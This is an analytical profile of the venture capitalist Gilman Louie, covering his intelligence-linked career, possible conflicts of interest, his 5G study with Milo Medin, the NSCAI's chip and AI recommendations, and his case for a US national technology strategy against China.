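# Gilman Louie on US–China technology and AI competition

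## Gilman Louie's career and his public statements on China

Gilman Louie is an American venture capitalist and former games publisher who has worked with the US intelligence agencies since 1999. He was the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funds. From 2018 to 2021 he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to study AI and national security.

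Louie holds that the United States and China are competing over a few platform technologies, including AI, microelectronics (computer chips and the industry that designs and makes them), biotechnology and quantum technology. He argues that China has a plan for leading in these fields and the United States does not. In a 2022 interview with The Record, *Gilman Louie and the dance with Wolf Warriors*, he said that innovation "doesn't help you compete against somebody with a plan". He also believes that American investors, left to themselves, will keep choosing software that pays back quickly over chips, robots and factories. He therefore wants a national technology strategy, carried out through what he calls a grand bargain with technology companies, Wall Street and manufacturers.

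A platform technology is one that many other products and industries depend on, so its leader shapes what others can make and sell. For example, anyone who writes a smartphone app has to follow the rules, and often pay the fees, that the owner of the phone's operating system sets. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries, through measures such as subsidies, loans, purchases or share stakes. A subsidy for buyers of domestically made electric cars is one example. A national technology strategy is a government plan that names priority technologies and directs money, people and rules towards them. A strategy for broadband alone might pay for cables to every home, train technicians and change planning rules so that crews can dig up the streets. Louie wants a strategy that covers a whole list of technologies.

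Louie told The Record that the United States doesn't have "very good industrial policy", and that it had responded to China's list of priority technologies with social networking companies, "because it's easy".

### From Tetris to the CIA

Louie began his career in computer games. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Gilman Louie* (2021), an official biography for a congressional hearing, he designed and developed Falcon, an F-16 flight simulator, and licensed Tetris from its Soviet developers. He founded and ran Spectrum HoloByte, a publicly traded company that the toy maker Hasbro later acquired, and he became chief creative officer of Hasbro's interactive division. He has a degree in business administration from San Francisco State University.

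Louie's years in the games industry still influence how he talks about China. In the 2022 interview he said that entertainment reveals more about a culture than news does, because it shows what people aspire to. He recalled that five years earlier, the typical modern Chinese drama followed a poor young founder who eventually listed a company on the NASDAQ. By 2022, he said, the heroes were closer to Tom Cruise, warning a recognisably American warship out of Chinese waters. This is a shrewd observation from someone who knows the trade, but it is an impression, and he offered no count of programmes to support it.

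In 1999 Louie moved to In-Q-Tel, which he ran until 2006. An ordinary venture capital firm buys shares in young companies to sell them at a profit. In-Q-Tel also invests in young companies, but it is a non-profit backed by CIA money, and its purpose is to bring useful technology to the intelligence agencies. It is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, according to a George Mason University biography from Louie's time on the NSCAI. It invests on behalf of a wide range of agencies, not only the CIA, according to *Gilman Louie*, a profile by Aerospike, a software company that he has advised.

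The arrangement is useful because much of the software a spy agency might want comes from start-ups, few of which know how to sell to one. An investor with contacts on both sides can fund a company early, explain what the agencies need and help them adopt the product, while the company keeps selling to other customers. Under Louie, In-Q-Tel backed and worked with more than 80 companies, including Keyhole, whose mapping software is now Google Earth, and Palantir, the data-analysis company.

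Accounts of In-Q-Tel repeatedly cite its successes, Keyhole and Palantir. Their success is little evidence of how the other companies fared, or of how these two would have done without the CIA's help. Still, the experience matters for Louie's later argument, because he has run an organisation that put public money into private companies for a public purpose, with professional investors choosing the companies. His current proposal is in some ways the same idea at a much larger scale.

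### Adviser and investor at once

After leaving In-Q-Tel, Louie co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, an early-stage venture capital firm in San Francisco, in 2006. The firm invests in fields including cyber security, predictive analytics, education and entertainment. He also joined the board of Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go.

From 2016 to 2020, Louie continued his government work as an expert and "special government employee" for the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense. Special government employees can work for the government part-time while keeping their private jobs. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the board for most of that period. Louie co-wrote two of the board's studies, one on how the Pentagon buys software and one on 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks.

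In May 2022 he joined the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. The White House announced the appointment on 4 May, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political organisations and their funders. The same year Secretary of State Antony Blinken picked him for the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board. In 2021 he had co-founded America's Frontier Fund, which invests in technologies it considers strategic and had early support from Schmidt and the investor Peter Thiel. *Working the Refs*, the Tech Transparency Project's critical study of Schmidt's influence in Washington, says the fund appeared to copy the In-Q-Tel model, and that In-Q-Tel itself had faced allegations of serious conflicts of interest among its trustees.

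Sources differ on Louie's title at the fund. America's Frontier Fund's *Team & Board of Directors*, from an older version of its website, lists him as chief executive, as does the Milken Institute's *Gilman Louie*, a speaker's biography for a 2024 event. Alsop Louie Partners' *Gilman Louie* also gives him that title, although it already describes his seats on the two Biden-era boards as past. But America's Frontier Fund's *Build the Future with Us* (2026), from a later copy of the fund's site, lists Louie and Brian Wilcove as joint managing partners and has no chief executive. The copy is at an unofficial web address, which calls for some caution, but it includes several names from the older team, and "managing partner" is probably right for 2026.

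He remains a partner at Alsop Louie. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gilman Louie* lists him as chairman of the federation, a science-policy group, and of the National Intelligence University, though at the university he chairs the board of visitors. Neither entry is dated, so it is less certain that he still holds these two posts in late 2026.

All this makes Louie unusually well informed, but it also gives him a financial interest in what he recommends. While helping to write the NSCAI's advice, he was chief executive and chairman of LookingGlass Cyber Solutions, according to George Mason University. The company's customers included the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force and the National Security Agency. He was also a director of Maxar, which sells satellite products and mapping to military and intelligence customers.

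The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (2023) criticized the fund more harshly. Jack Poulson, who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, had published audio from a technology finance event in Manhattan on 1 February 2023. In the recording, a man who introduced himself as Tom, standing in for the fund's president, Jordan Blashek, talked about investing in "choke points", small suppliers that large industries can't do without. His example was a component with a total market of $200 million on which $50 billion of company value depended. He said that if China were the only maker of such a part and fighting broke out in the Pacific, the investment would rise tenfold overnight. The Intercept pointed out that the fund's chief executive was then advising President Biden on geopolitical crises, and that the fund had reportedly asked lawmakers for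 $1 billion. The fund did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

The speaker was not Louie, and nothing in the story shows that Louie shaped his advice to suit his investments. Someone who sincerely believes American supply chains are fragile would invest in fixing them. But companies Louie backs stand to gain if Washington adopts his priorities, so his statements about what the country needs warrant the same checking as any interested party's.

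### What the NSCAI was, and who wrote its report

Congress created the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it how the United States should develop AI and related technologies for national security. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, many of whom came from the technology industry. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in the first Trump administration, nominated Louie. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair.

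The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its *Final Report* in March 2021. The 751-page report included more than 100 recommendations and draft legislation. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They also asked the government for a single, authoritative list of the technologies that would decide national competitiveness.

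Four of the commissioners appeared before two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. According to the transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the chairman, James Langevin, introduced Louie as the commissioner who had worked on protecting and building on AI advantages, marshalling global cooperation, and analysing and responding to threats. According to George Mason University, Louie's work on technological advantage covered AI, hypersonics, trusted semiconductors, 5G, quantum computing and biology. So he worked on the parts of the report closest to his own argument. The commissioners' request for a list also resembles his later remark that America should simply take China's list. The published documents don't show whether he brought that idea to the commission or got it there.

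Quoting the report as Louie's own words would therefore be a mistake. The written testimony for the hearing is no better a guide to his personal views, since Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) stated in *Joint Written Testimony* that they appeared on behalf of all the commissioners. Even his spoken opening statement largely repeats the commission's wording. He told the subcommittees that adversaries were harvesting data on Americans to build profiles of their "beliefs, behavior, and biological makeup", a phrase that also appears in both the report and the joint testimony.

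One argument can safely be attributed to Louie himself, because he made it outside the joint testimony and later repeated it. When Langevin asked him why foreign talent mattered so much, Louie replied that China knew it could not match America's top 1 percent in AI and planned instead to apply what Americans discovered. No such sentence appears in the joint testimony. He made nearly the same argument to The Record a year later, adding that the "next 9%" were the people China wanted to keep at home.

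### A guide to his statements

The earliest of the main sources is *The 5G Ecosystem* (Medin and Louie, 2019), a study for the Defense Innovation Board of what 5G meant for the Pentagon. Louie wrote it with Milo Medin, and their individual contributions are not marked. In May 2021 Louie gave his own views on a panel at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation.

Louie's interview with The Record, the news site of the security company Recorded Future, is the fullest account of his thinking in his own words. The interview, which was edited for clarity, is undated, but its introduction describes him as newly appointed to the Intelligence Advisory Board, which places it in 2022. He said Chinese leaders believe they are recovering a position their country held in 1820 and lost in a "hundred years of humiliation", and that they see this recovery as a matter of national survival.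 His biggest fear was a weak China facing a weak United States, because he thought leaders in trouble at home look for an enemy abroad and are tempted by a weak one. He did not object to rivalry itself, and named cleaning up the environment and exploring space as worthwhile areas for competition.

Louie was speaking off the cuff in the interview and made some mistakes. For example, he called 2049 the hundredth anniversary of the Communist Party, which was founded in 1921, when it is the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. Figures and dates from the interview need checking before anyone relies on them.

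The other long conversation with Louie as the only guest is *Gilman Louie* (2023), an hour-long episode of The Realignment podcast about frontier technologies and how the United States can outcompete China.

| Date | Statement | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2019 | 5G study for the Defense Innovation Board | Joint: Medin and Louie |
| March 2021 | NSCAI final report | Collective: all 15 commissioners |
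| 12 March 2021 | Written testimony to the House | Joint: Schmidt and colleagues, for the whole commission |
| 12 March 2021 | Spoken testimony to the House | Louie: opening statement largely in the commission's wording, answers his own |
| May 2021 | Brookings panel | Louie, among other speakers |
| 2022 | Interview with The Record | Louie alone |
| 2 November 2023 | Podcast with The Realignment | Louie alone |
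| 2024 | Milken Institute panel on US economic growth | Louie, among other speakers |

Apart from the 2024 panel, dated talks, articles or interviews by Louie from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find, and his most detailed statement on China is more than four years old. The closest recent source is the 2026 text of his fund's website, where the fund refers to "global strategic competition" and prefers microelectronics and other foundational technologies over applications. The wording fits what he said in 2022, but it is unsigned marketing text written to attract founders.

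## Why Louie sees a competition over technology platforms

The 5G study Louie wrote with Milo Medin in 2019 is his fullest explanation of how a lead in one technology can turn into control of many others. A new generation of mobile networks arrives about once a decade, and in 2019 phone companies were starting to replace 4G with the faster 5G. Medin and Louie argued that the first country to widely deploy a new generation gains the sales, the suppliers and the power to set standards. They called this first-mover advantage and thought China would get it.

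### How a lead in networks spreads

Their model was the American success with 4G. In the early 2010s AT&T and Verizon built 4G networks across the United States, using radio frequencies they had won at auction in 2008. These networks were about ten times as fast as 3G, so people bought new phones with faster chips. Apple, Google, Facebook, Netflix and others then had a large home market for applications that needed the extra speed. When other countries built 4G networks, American companies were ready to sell their phones and applications there too.

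A supplier of network equipment that loses sales has less to spend on research for its next products, so it is likely to lose still more sales. Medin and Louie thought this would happen to Western suppliers even if Washington banned Chinese equipment, because the American market was too small to support them. Customers also find it hard to switch back, since the company that supplies the radio equipment often dictates the choice of core network, the central system that directs traffic and checks who each user is. An operator that wants to drop a supplier may therefore have to rebuild nearly its entire network.

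The study was for the Pentagon, whose forces often depend on local networks when they operate abroad. A week after it came out, Borghard and Lonergan suggested in *The Overlooked Military Implications of the 5G Debate* that if American forces were fighting somewhere that mattered to China, Beijing might use Huawei, the largest Chinese equipment maker, to intercept or block their communications.

Medin and Louie's account of wireless history shows that leading one generation helped Europe and Japan but didn't protect them in the next. Europe led in 2G, then lost time in 3G because its governments held slow auctions for new frequencies. Japan led in 3G, then lost the smartphone market to the United States in 4G.

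Some of their evidence for the benefits of leading is also weak. They cited estimates that 4G contributed to 70 percent growth in the American wireless industry between 2011 and 2014 and increased its jobs by more than 80 percent. These figures come from a study by Recon Analytics, a consultancy, on the website of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. CTIA's members wanted more spectrum from the government, so they had a reason to publicise large gains.

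Huawei's growth is more striking, but it doesn't fit the theory very well because it came in the 4G decade, when the United States was supposed to be in the lead. Huawei's revenue rose from about $28 billion in 2009 to $107 billion in 2018, while Ericsson's fell from $27.9 billion to $23.9 billion and Nokia's from $57.6 billion to $26.6 billion, partly because Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft. The American advantage was evidently in phones and internet services, and it didn't stop Huawei from taking over much of the equipment market.

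Something other than moving first must explain that. Borghard and Lonergan thought many allies refused to ban Huawei because it was so much cheaper. But Medin and Louie had already written that Chinese equipment was in many cases better as well as cheaper.

### Why the choice of radio frequencies mattered

Every mobile network uses a range of radio frequencies, or spectrum, and a phone works only on the frequencies that its chips and antennas support. Countries had two main options for 5G: sub-6 spectrum, which is below 6 gigahertz (GHz), and millimetre-wave spectrum, which runs from about 24 to 300 GHz. Most of the world was planning to use the part of sub-6 around 3 and 4 GHz. Millimetre-wave can carry data at up to 20 times the speed of 4G, but its signal doesn't travel far, and a wall, a tree or a human body can block it. Sub-6 signals pass through obstacles more easily because their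 frequencies are lower.

American carriers were betting on millimetre waves largely because the government, and the military in particular, already occupied the best sub-6 frequencies. Moving federal users elsewhere typically took about ten years, and even sharing the frequencies had taken more than five.

About six months into an early test in Sacramento, Verizon's roughly 150 base stations could offer service to only about 6 percent of residential addresses in the areas that the research firm MoffettNathanson examined. A mobile service would probably have done worse, because Verizon had picked dense neighbourhoods and was connecting homes, which is easier than connecting people on the move.

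Google also compared the two options for the Defense Innovation Board. It estimated what share of Americans each would reach from the same 72,735 existing towers and rooftops:

| Spectrum | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Millimetre wave (28 GHz) | 11.6% | 3.9% |
| Sub-6 (3.4 GHz) | 57.4% | 21.2% |

Google gave the millimetre-wave network more spectrum, but it still reached only about a fifth as many people. Carriers would have needed about 13 million base stations on utility poles, costing $400 billion, to bring the lower speed to 72 percent of Americans. Verizon and AT&T already owed about $295 billion combined.

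Even a carrier that could afford all this would have needed other countries to use the same spectrum. "It is impossible to lead in the 5G field without followers," Medin and Louie wrote. If the rest of the world chose sub-6, manufacturers would design their chips, phones and base stations for it, and few companies would make equipment for the US network.

They therefore urged the Pentagon to share some of its frequencies, beginning with the ones China was using. This was practical because chips for those frequencies were already on sale, while adding a new band to a phone's radio takes about two years. They also proposed a tariff of, say, 75 percent on any product from any country found to have a backdoor or a serious security flaw.

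### How the forecast has held up

Medin and Louie expected China's early start to bring its equipment makers many more sales. They also thought Chinese handsets and internet services were "likely to become dominant, even if they are excluded from the US".

The US government did change its spectrum policy. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses commercial frequencies, auctioned the range from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz in 2020–21 and a band the military had used, from 3.45 to 3.55 GHz, in 2021–22. The study can't have been the only cause, because the commission had begun work on the first range in 2018. Since the government made the change Medin and Louie had asked for, their warning that the US would build a network other countries would not adopt was never properly tested.

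*Regaining America's Edge in Network Technologies*, a 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, lists other measures that followed: a ban on Chinese equipment, a programme to remove what was already installed, a national spectrum strategy in 2023 and a $1.5 billion fund for new suppliers. The policy group, which Schmidt founded after the NSCAI, was still asking the Pentagon to give up or share underused frequencies six years after Medin and Louie had made much the same request.

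China, meanwhile, built first and on a huge scale. According to the same memo, it has more than 4 million 5G base stations, and 206 per 100,000 people against 77 in the United States. The two Chinese figures probably come from different dates, since 4 million stations for 1.4 billion people would be about 290 per 100,000, but the gap with the United States is large on either figure.

The forecast for network equipment has been fairly accurate. Huawei had 28 percent of the world market for telecommunications equipment in late 2018, according to an estimate Medin and Louie cited. In the first half of 2025 it had 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for Nokia and 12 percent for Ericsson, according to data from the market research firm Dell'Oro Group in TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* (2025). The two estimates come from different firms, so the three-point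 rise may not mean much. Outside China, Huawei led narrowly, with 21 percent to Nokia's 17 and Ericsson's 16.

Huawei also ranked first in all six kinds of equipment that Dell'Oro tracked in 2025, and it continued to spend more on research than its competitors, Signal Integrity Journal (2026) reported. Medin and Louie had feared this research advantage. In the first half of 2026, Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three more points of market share outside China, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). Some of that loss has little to do with 5G, because demand from AI data centres was increasing sales of optical and routing equipment, which some suppliers sell more of than others.

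The Western suppliers Ericsson and Nokia are still in business and rank second and third in radio network equipment, behind Huawei, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026). The article also reports that the top five companies, none of them American, share 96 percent of the market.

Their position in China is much worse. Ericsson's workforce in Northeast Asia fell from about 14,000 in mid-2021 to about 9,500 by the end of 2025. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson* (2026) warns that 6G could split into Western and Chinese versions. Medin and Louie also warned of a split, but they expected the American choice of frequencies to cause it. The more likely cause now is that each side shuts out the other's suppliers.

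Chinese handsets have not become dominant. Chinese brands had just over 30 percent of the world market in 2018. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and Apple together had 45 percent, according to estimates by the research firm Omdia in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* (2026). That leaves at most 55 percent for all other makers, including the Chinese ones. Chinese brands may well have grown a lot since 2018, but the largest maker, Samsung, is South Korean. Most Chinese phones sold abroad also run Google's Android, so an American company still sets many of the rules for what they can do.

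That quarter was unusually bad for Chinese makers. Memory costs had risen about 350 percent in a year, which hurts cheap phones most, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) describes the Chinese brands as especially exposed. Omdia's later figures, reported in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*, show that Xiaomi's shipments fell 29 percent and OPPO's 39 percent, while Apple's held steady. A shortage of memory chips isn't evidence against first-mover advantage, but seven years is a long time for dominance not to have arrived.

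The forecast about internet services remains untested, and sales of equipment and phones can't settle it. A fair test would compare what Chinese and American services earn outside their home markets and show whether 5G caused any difference. Even TikTok's success wouldn't prove much on its own, because Medin and Louie already named it as a growing force in 2019, before China's 5G networks had opened to the public.

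5G also may not have changed services as much as 4G did. Many of its features need a "standalone" network, which has a new 5G core instead of the old 4G one. Most operators still haven't opened such networks to a broad base of customers, according to Siân Morgan of Dell'Oro, quoted in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. If few people can use these features, few companies will build products that depend on them, and being first to 5G is worth less.

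### From 5G to China's list

By 2022 Louie was treating 5G as one example of a wider failure. He told The Record that Americans were telling everyone not to use Chinese 5G but had been too short-sighted to invest in the technology themselves. He then gave the list of technologies that he attributes to China: microelectronics, AI and machine learning, quantum sciences, advanced manufacturing, advanced communication, synthetic biology and "biotech fusion". He didn't explain "biotech fusion" or name a Chinese document as his source.

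The phrase "platform technologies" for such a list came from Schmidt, who used it in his opening speech at the May 2021 event in the Brookings Institution's *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021). He called for a national strategy for each technology. Louie spoke later, in the panel discussion, and treated chips as central. He said AI, 5G, quantum computing and biotechnology are all "driven by our ability to compute".

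He therefore makes his most detailed case for microelectronics. He told the panel that the United States was two generations ahead in chip design and software but relied on factories overseas. The factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) were only 110 miles from Chinese missile batteries. If China cut off the supply, he said, Americans would lose consumer electronics and the chips in their intelligence and military systems. The NSCAI had recommended $35 billion in federal money, which he called a "downpayment". In 2022 he added that 90 percent of America's advanced chips came from TSMC.

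The argument about chips differs from the one about 5G, where the fear was that a rival would set the standards and take the market. The leading chip manufacturer is in a friendly place, and the fear is that a war or blockade would stop deliveries. A country could guard against that without leading the world in chip-making, for instance by having enough factories at home or in safer countries. Louie tends to treat the two dangers as one, though they may need different remedies.

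He says much less about biotechnology. At Brookings he mentioned it only as something that needs computing power, and when the moderator said they had "barely scratched the surface" of the subject, he agreed but did not elaborate. In 2022 he named it without discussing it.

Quantum technology is another field that Louie named in the interview but did not discuss. The 2019 study contains one argument about it. Medin and Louie advised the Pentagon to adopt new ways of exchanging encryption keys, the secret codes that let two computers communicate privately, because they expected the existing public-key methods to fail eventually and China was investing in quantum computing. This is a reason to protect American secrets, but it doesn't show that whoever leads in quantum computing will control other industries.

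### AI in conflict and at work

Louie has said more about what AI will do than about how a country could use it to dominate a market. At Brookings he said that intelligence agencies stood to gain more from AI than any other part of national security. He thought AI could help at every stage of their work, from deciding what to look for, to collecting and analysing information, to telling the people who can act on it. A daily briefing for the president is too slow for a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds. Adversaries might also use AI to spread false information or hide their intentions, so the United States would need better AI to detect the deception.

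In 2022 he extended this argument to cyber defence, which he said then consisted largely of people staring at screens and emailing each other about possible threats. He expected it to become "machine-on-machine, algorithm-on-algorithm", with each side's software competing against the other's. Winning would then depend on how well a country had integrated its systems, and he thought China was better at this than the United States, whose systems were excellent individually but didn't work well together. As evidence he cited the war in Ukraine, where he said Russia's strong cyber and electronic warfare units worked separately and the better-integrated Ukrainians had outmanoeuvred them in the information war. His conclusion about Russia is reasonable, but it provides little evidence of how well China's systems work together.

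Louie sees an American advantage in how the military makes decisions. He told the Brookings panel that the United States lets officers and enlisted troops make critical decisions themselves and should use AI to help them choose well, unlike rivals who want AI for central control. He also said that American companies' attention to testing, safety and fairness set them apart from foreign competitors.

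None of this shows that the 5G mechanism works for AI. A phone has to match the frequencies of its network, so one country's choice of frequencies can limit another's. But a company can often switch AI models without rebuilding anything. Louie doesn't discuss this difference, which affects how much control an AI leader would have.

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Louie, himself a venture capitalist, warned that within ten years AI could displace white-collar as well as blue-collar workers, including lawyers, accountants and doctors. "Some of us will make a lot of money doing that," he said, but he doubted that the country wanted to end up there. He preferred AI systems that act as "human force multipliers", where the machine does the drudgery and the person's skill still makes the difference to the result. A doctor with such a system might see more patients, or spend longer with each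 one, instead of losing the job.

The idea is attractive, but Louie didn't say how to bring it about. The same software can help ten accountants do more work or let a firm keep only five of them. The firm, not the designer, decides which. If replacing people is as profitable as he says, investors will keep funding it unless something changes their incentives.

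## Louie's case for a national strategy and rebuilt industry

Louie blames the same pursuit of quick profits for America's lost manufacturing. A company that makes chips or robots needs labs and machinery long before it has much to sell, and in 2022 he estimated that "it takes 10 years to cook a company". Software companies need less money and grow faster. He told The Record that backing them had been "like printing money" for twenty years, with investors trading companies at 40 times their annual revenue.

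The extra time lowers an investor's annual return. An investment that triples in five years earns about 25 percent a year, but only about 12 percent if it takes ten. Most venture funds also aim to pay their investors back within about ten years, so a chip company that a fund backs halfway through that period may not be ready to be sold in time.

Louie argued that the software profits depended on hardware that investors had paid for between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. His examples were Qualcomm, Nvidia, the revival of Apple and the x86 processors in most personal computers. Without another round of such investment, he said, American technology was "about ready to run out of gas".

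In *The Missing Middle*, Ilsley-Greene interviews Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, who also sees a gap in American funding. Khan's report compares how the United States and China finance companies that grow out of scientific research, and proposes four ways to fill the gap without copying China's "dysfunction".

But two of Louie's examples, Qualcomm and Nvidia, make it harder to blame investors for the lost factories. Both companies design chips and pay others, mainly TSMC, to make them, so the factories were in Asia even though investors had backed hardware. A modern chip factory also costs far more than a venture fund can raise, so large companies and governments pay for nearly all of them. The appeal of software may well explain why the United States has few young chip companies, but where the big manufacturers build depends more on costs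 and subsidies.

Louie said that China's leaders understood the value of patient investment. He said they were happy to let America do the inventing, but that "innovation doesn't help you compete against somebody with a plan". He granted that Americans are more creative, and that China is held back because failure there "is not an option".

His details about the plan are less reliable. He told a U.S. House hearing in 2021 that China aimed to compete with the United States in AI by 2025, under Made in China 2025, and to surpass it by 2030. Made in China 2025 is a manufacturing plan from 2015. The 2030 goal comes from a separate 2017 AI plan, which subcommittee chair Stephen Lynch had cited earlier in the hearing. Louie also thought that at least 13 of China's 15 top leaders were engineers or had doctorates. That fits 2002, when all nine members of the party's top committee had trained as engineers,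 better than 2022, when most of the seven members had not.

### The grand bargain

Louie wants technology companies, Wall Street and manufacturers to join a "grand bargain" that would "put the rest of America to work". He didn't set out its terms in the interview. The best guide to the government's side of the bargain is a written answer he gave Congress in 2021. He said the federal government, as the country's largest buyer of advanced technology, should use its buying power to speed up development and adoption. He added that the Pentagon should buy commercial products whenever it can and pay for special government versions only where the market has nothing suitable.

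A reliable customer would help with the ten-year problem, because a robot maker with a large Pentagon order could borrow against it and build a factory sooner. But Louie doesn't explain the hardest part of the bargain, which is what would persuade Wall Street to accept slower returns on everything the government doesn't buy.

When an interviewer offered Louie an imaginary $1 billion to invest, and then $2 billion, he said neither was enough. He wanted $25 billion for a state-of-the-art American chip fab, "built by Americans, run by Americans, producing chips for American companies".

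The price was realistic. In January 2022 Intel had announced two fabs in Ohio for more than $20 billion. But besides money, a fab needs engineers who can get most of the chips on each silicon wafer to work, and customers willing to move their designs from TSMC.

A fab run by Americans would also depend on foreign machines. Robert Work, the NSCAI's vice chairman, told Congress in a written answer that the United States and its allies together controlled the advanced equipment that prints circuits on silicon. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines. Louie's fab would protect the United States against losing Taiwan's chips but would not make it self-sufficient.

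The bargain is also meant to spread good jobs. Louie said that San Francisco, San Jose, San Diego, Seattle and Boston had 90 percent of the country's innovation jobs, while other places got work picking packages "on lines that look like prisons".

The 90 percent figure is wrong, probably because Louie misremembered a well-known study. *The Case for Growth Centers* (2019), written by Robert Atkinson, Mark Muro and Jacob Whiton for Brookings and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, found that the same five metropolitan areas accounted for more than 90 percent of the *growth* in innovation jobs between 2005 and 2017. Their share of all such jobs rose from 17.6 percent to 22.8 percent.

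Louie's complaint about that growth is fair, but a chip plant would do little to fix the problem. Intel expected its two Ohio plants to employ about 3,000 people. Spreading jobs across the country would take many more employers, and probably other kinds of business.

### Taiwan and the danger of weakness

Louie bases much of his case for a home-built fab on America's reliance on Taiwan for chips. He said that "90% of our advanced chips" came from TSMC, and asked what would happen to the American economy if the company "goes boom, or gets taken over".

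Louie's 90 percent figure is close to a widely quoted 2021 estimate by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. They estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations, and South Korea had the rest. The estimate measured where factories were, not where American companies bought their chips. It also left out Intel's newest American production, which fell just outside the cut-off although its chips were comparable to some that TSMC made. Louie's figure was therefore a reasonable approximation for the newest chips in 2022, but too precise as a figure for American purchases.

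He did not think an invasion was imminent. He said Ukraine had shown China what happens when a country resists, and that a Chinese army would have to cross a wide stretch of water and keep itself supplied. He also thought China's sergeants and other non-commissioned officers were as weak as Russia's.

He worried more about the following decade. He said China would finish modernising its forces by 2027, while the next generation of American ships and aircraft would not arrive until 2035, and Chinese leaders might be tempted to act in between. He also said China had moved its modernisation deadline forward from 2035 to 2027, but it had added a 2027 goal and kept the 2035 one, so the gap is less clear-cut than he suggested.

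Louie expected the United States to be economically vulnerable in the same years, because China was "scheduled to overtake" it by 2030. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, had forecast this in December 2021, but a year later it moved the date to 2036.

China's economy has since shrunk relative to America's, from about three quarters of its size in 2021 to less than two thirds in 2024, according to World Bank figures in dollars. To catch up by 2030, it would have to grow more than 7 percentage points a year faster than the American economy in dollar terms. Higher American inflation and a strong dollar explain part of the change, and China has had the larger economy since the mid-2010s after adjusting for its lower prices. But by the usual dollar measure, Louie's forecast is almost certain to fail.

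Louie most fears a weak China facing a weak United States. Rebuilding American industry would address only the American weakness. Export controls that hold back Chinese industry could make China weaker, and Louie had asked Congress for stronger controls a year earlier. He didn't say how to keep China from gaining the lead without also making it weaker and more dangerous.

### What he asked Congress to do

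Louie said little about factories when he testified in March 2021, and Schmidt made the spoken case for new fabs. Louie mentioned microelectronics only as one of several fields in which American companies should have to disclose direct or indirect investment from countries such as China and Russia. He expected most of it to be harmless, but said "it's hard to protect what you don't know" is happening.

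Louie described the existing system for reviewing foreign investments as "fundamentally" voluntary. Most investors could choose whether to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews investments for security risks, but since 2018 the rules had required notice of some investments in critical technology.

He also complained that technology companies had waited years for the government to list the technologies it considered critical. The White House had published a list of 20 fields in October 2020, but it put no legal duties on companies, so they still had to guess which investments they needed to report.

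His most detailed proposals concerned people. He wanted visas for foreigners who had doctorates in science or technology and passed security screening, and for entrepreneurs who would create jobs in the United States. He also wanted to open existing visas for exceptional talent to AI specialists who lacked the usual publication record. He said not everyone needed a degree. Enlisted troops already knew a good deal about AI from video games, he said, and the Pentagon could train and certify them. He said junior officers with technical skills were leaving because their seniors did not understand what the technology could do.

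Louie praised open science as an American advantage that China could not match, and asked Congress not to give it up. But he asked what use it was to lead in research "if the other guy can just simply steal it". He wanted the government to share information about threats with universities and companies, reform intellectual property law and modernise export controls. He recognised that these measures could hinder innovation and said the country could protect only what was most vital. He did not say who would decide what that was, or how, although a university laboratory would face that problem each time a Chinese student applied to join it.

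Louie spoke of allies mainly as partners in deterring theft and cyberattacks. The joint testimony by Schmidt and his fellow commissioners went further, calling for an American-led coalition on emerging technology, an international AI research institute, and export controls on chip-making equipment coordinated among allies.

### The commission's council and its chip money

The commissioners also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy and make sure agencies carried it out. If an American company wants to sell chip-making machines to China, for example, the Pentagon might object on military grounds, while the Commerce Department worries about lost sales and science officials worry about lost research income. The council would have weighed all three concerns against the same strategy.

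President Biden did not create the council, and there is no sign that President Trump has. This is a major gap in the plan, because the commissioners designed their recommendations to work together and the council was supposed to coordinate them.

The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to have several domestic sources of the most advanced chips. Their final report recommended $12 billion for research over five years and a refundable tax credit worth 40 percent of the cost of a new chip factory. A company that spent $10 billion would get $4 billion back, even if it owed less than that in tax.

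Companies from allied countries could also claim the credit, so the commission's plan could have paid TSMC to build in Arizona. Louie, in 2022, called for a fab that Americans would build and run. The commission's approach is quicker because TSMC already knows how to make the chips, but Louie's would leave the know-how in American hands if Taiwan fell.

The commissioners also proposed a network of regional innovation clusters, which fits Louie's wish to spread technology jobs. They presented all these measures together, and the testimony doesn't show which ones he had pressed for.

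### America's Frontier Fund

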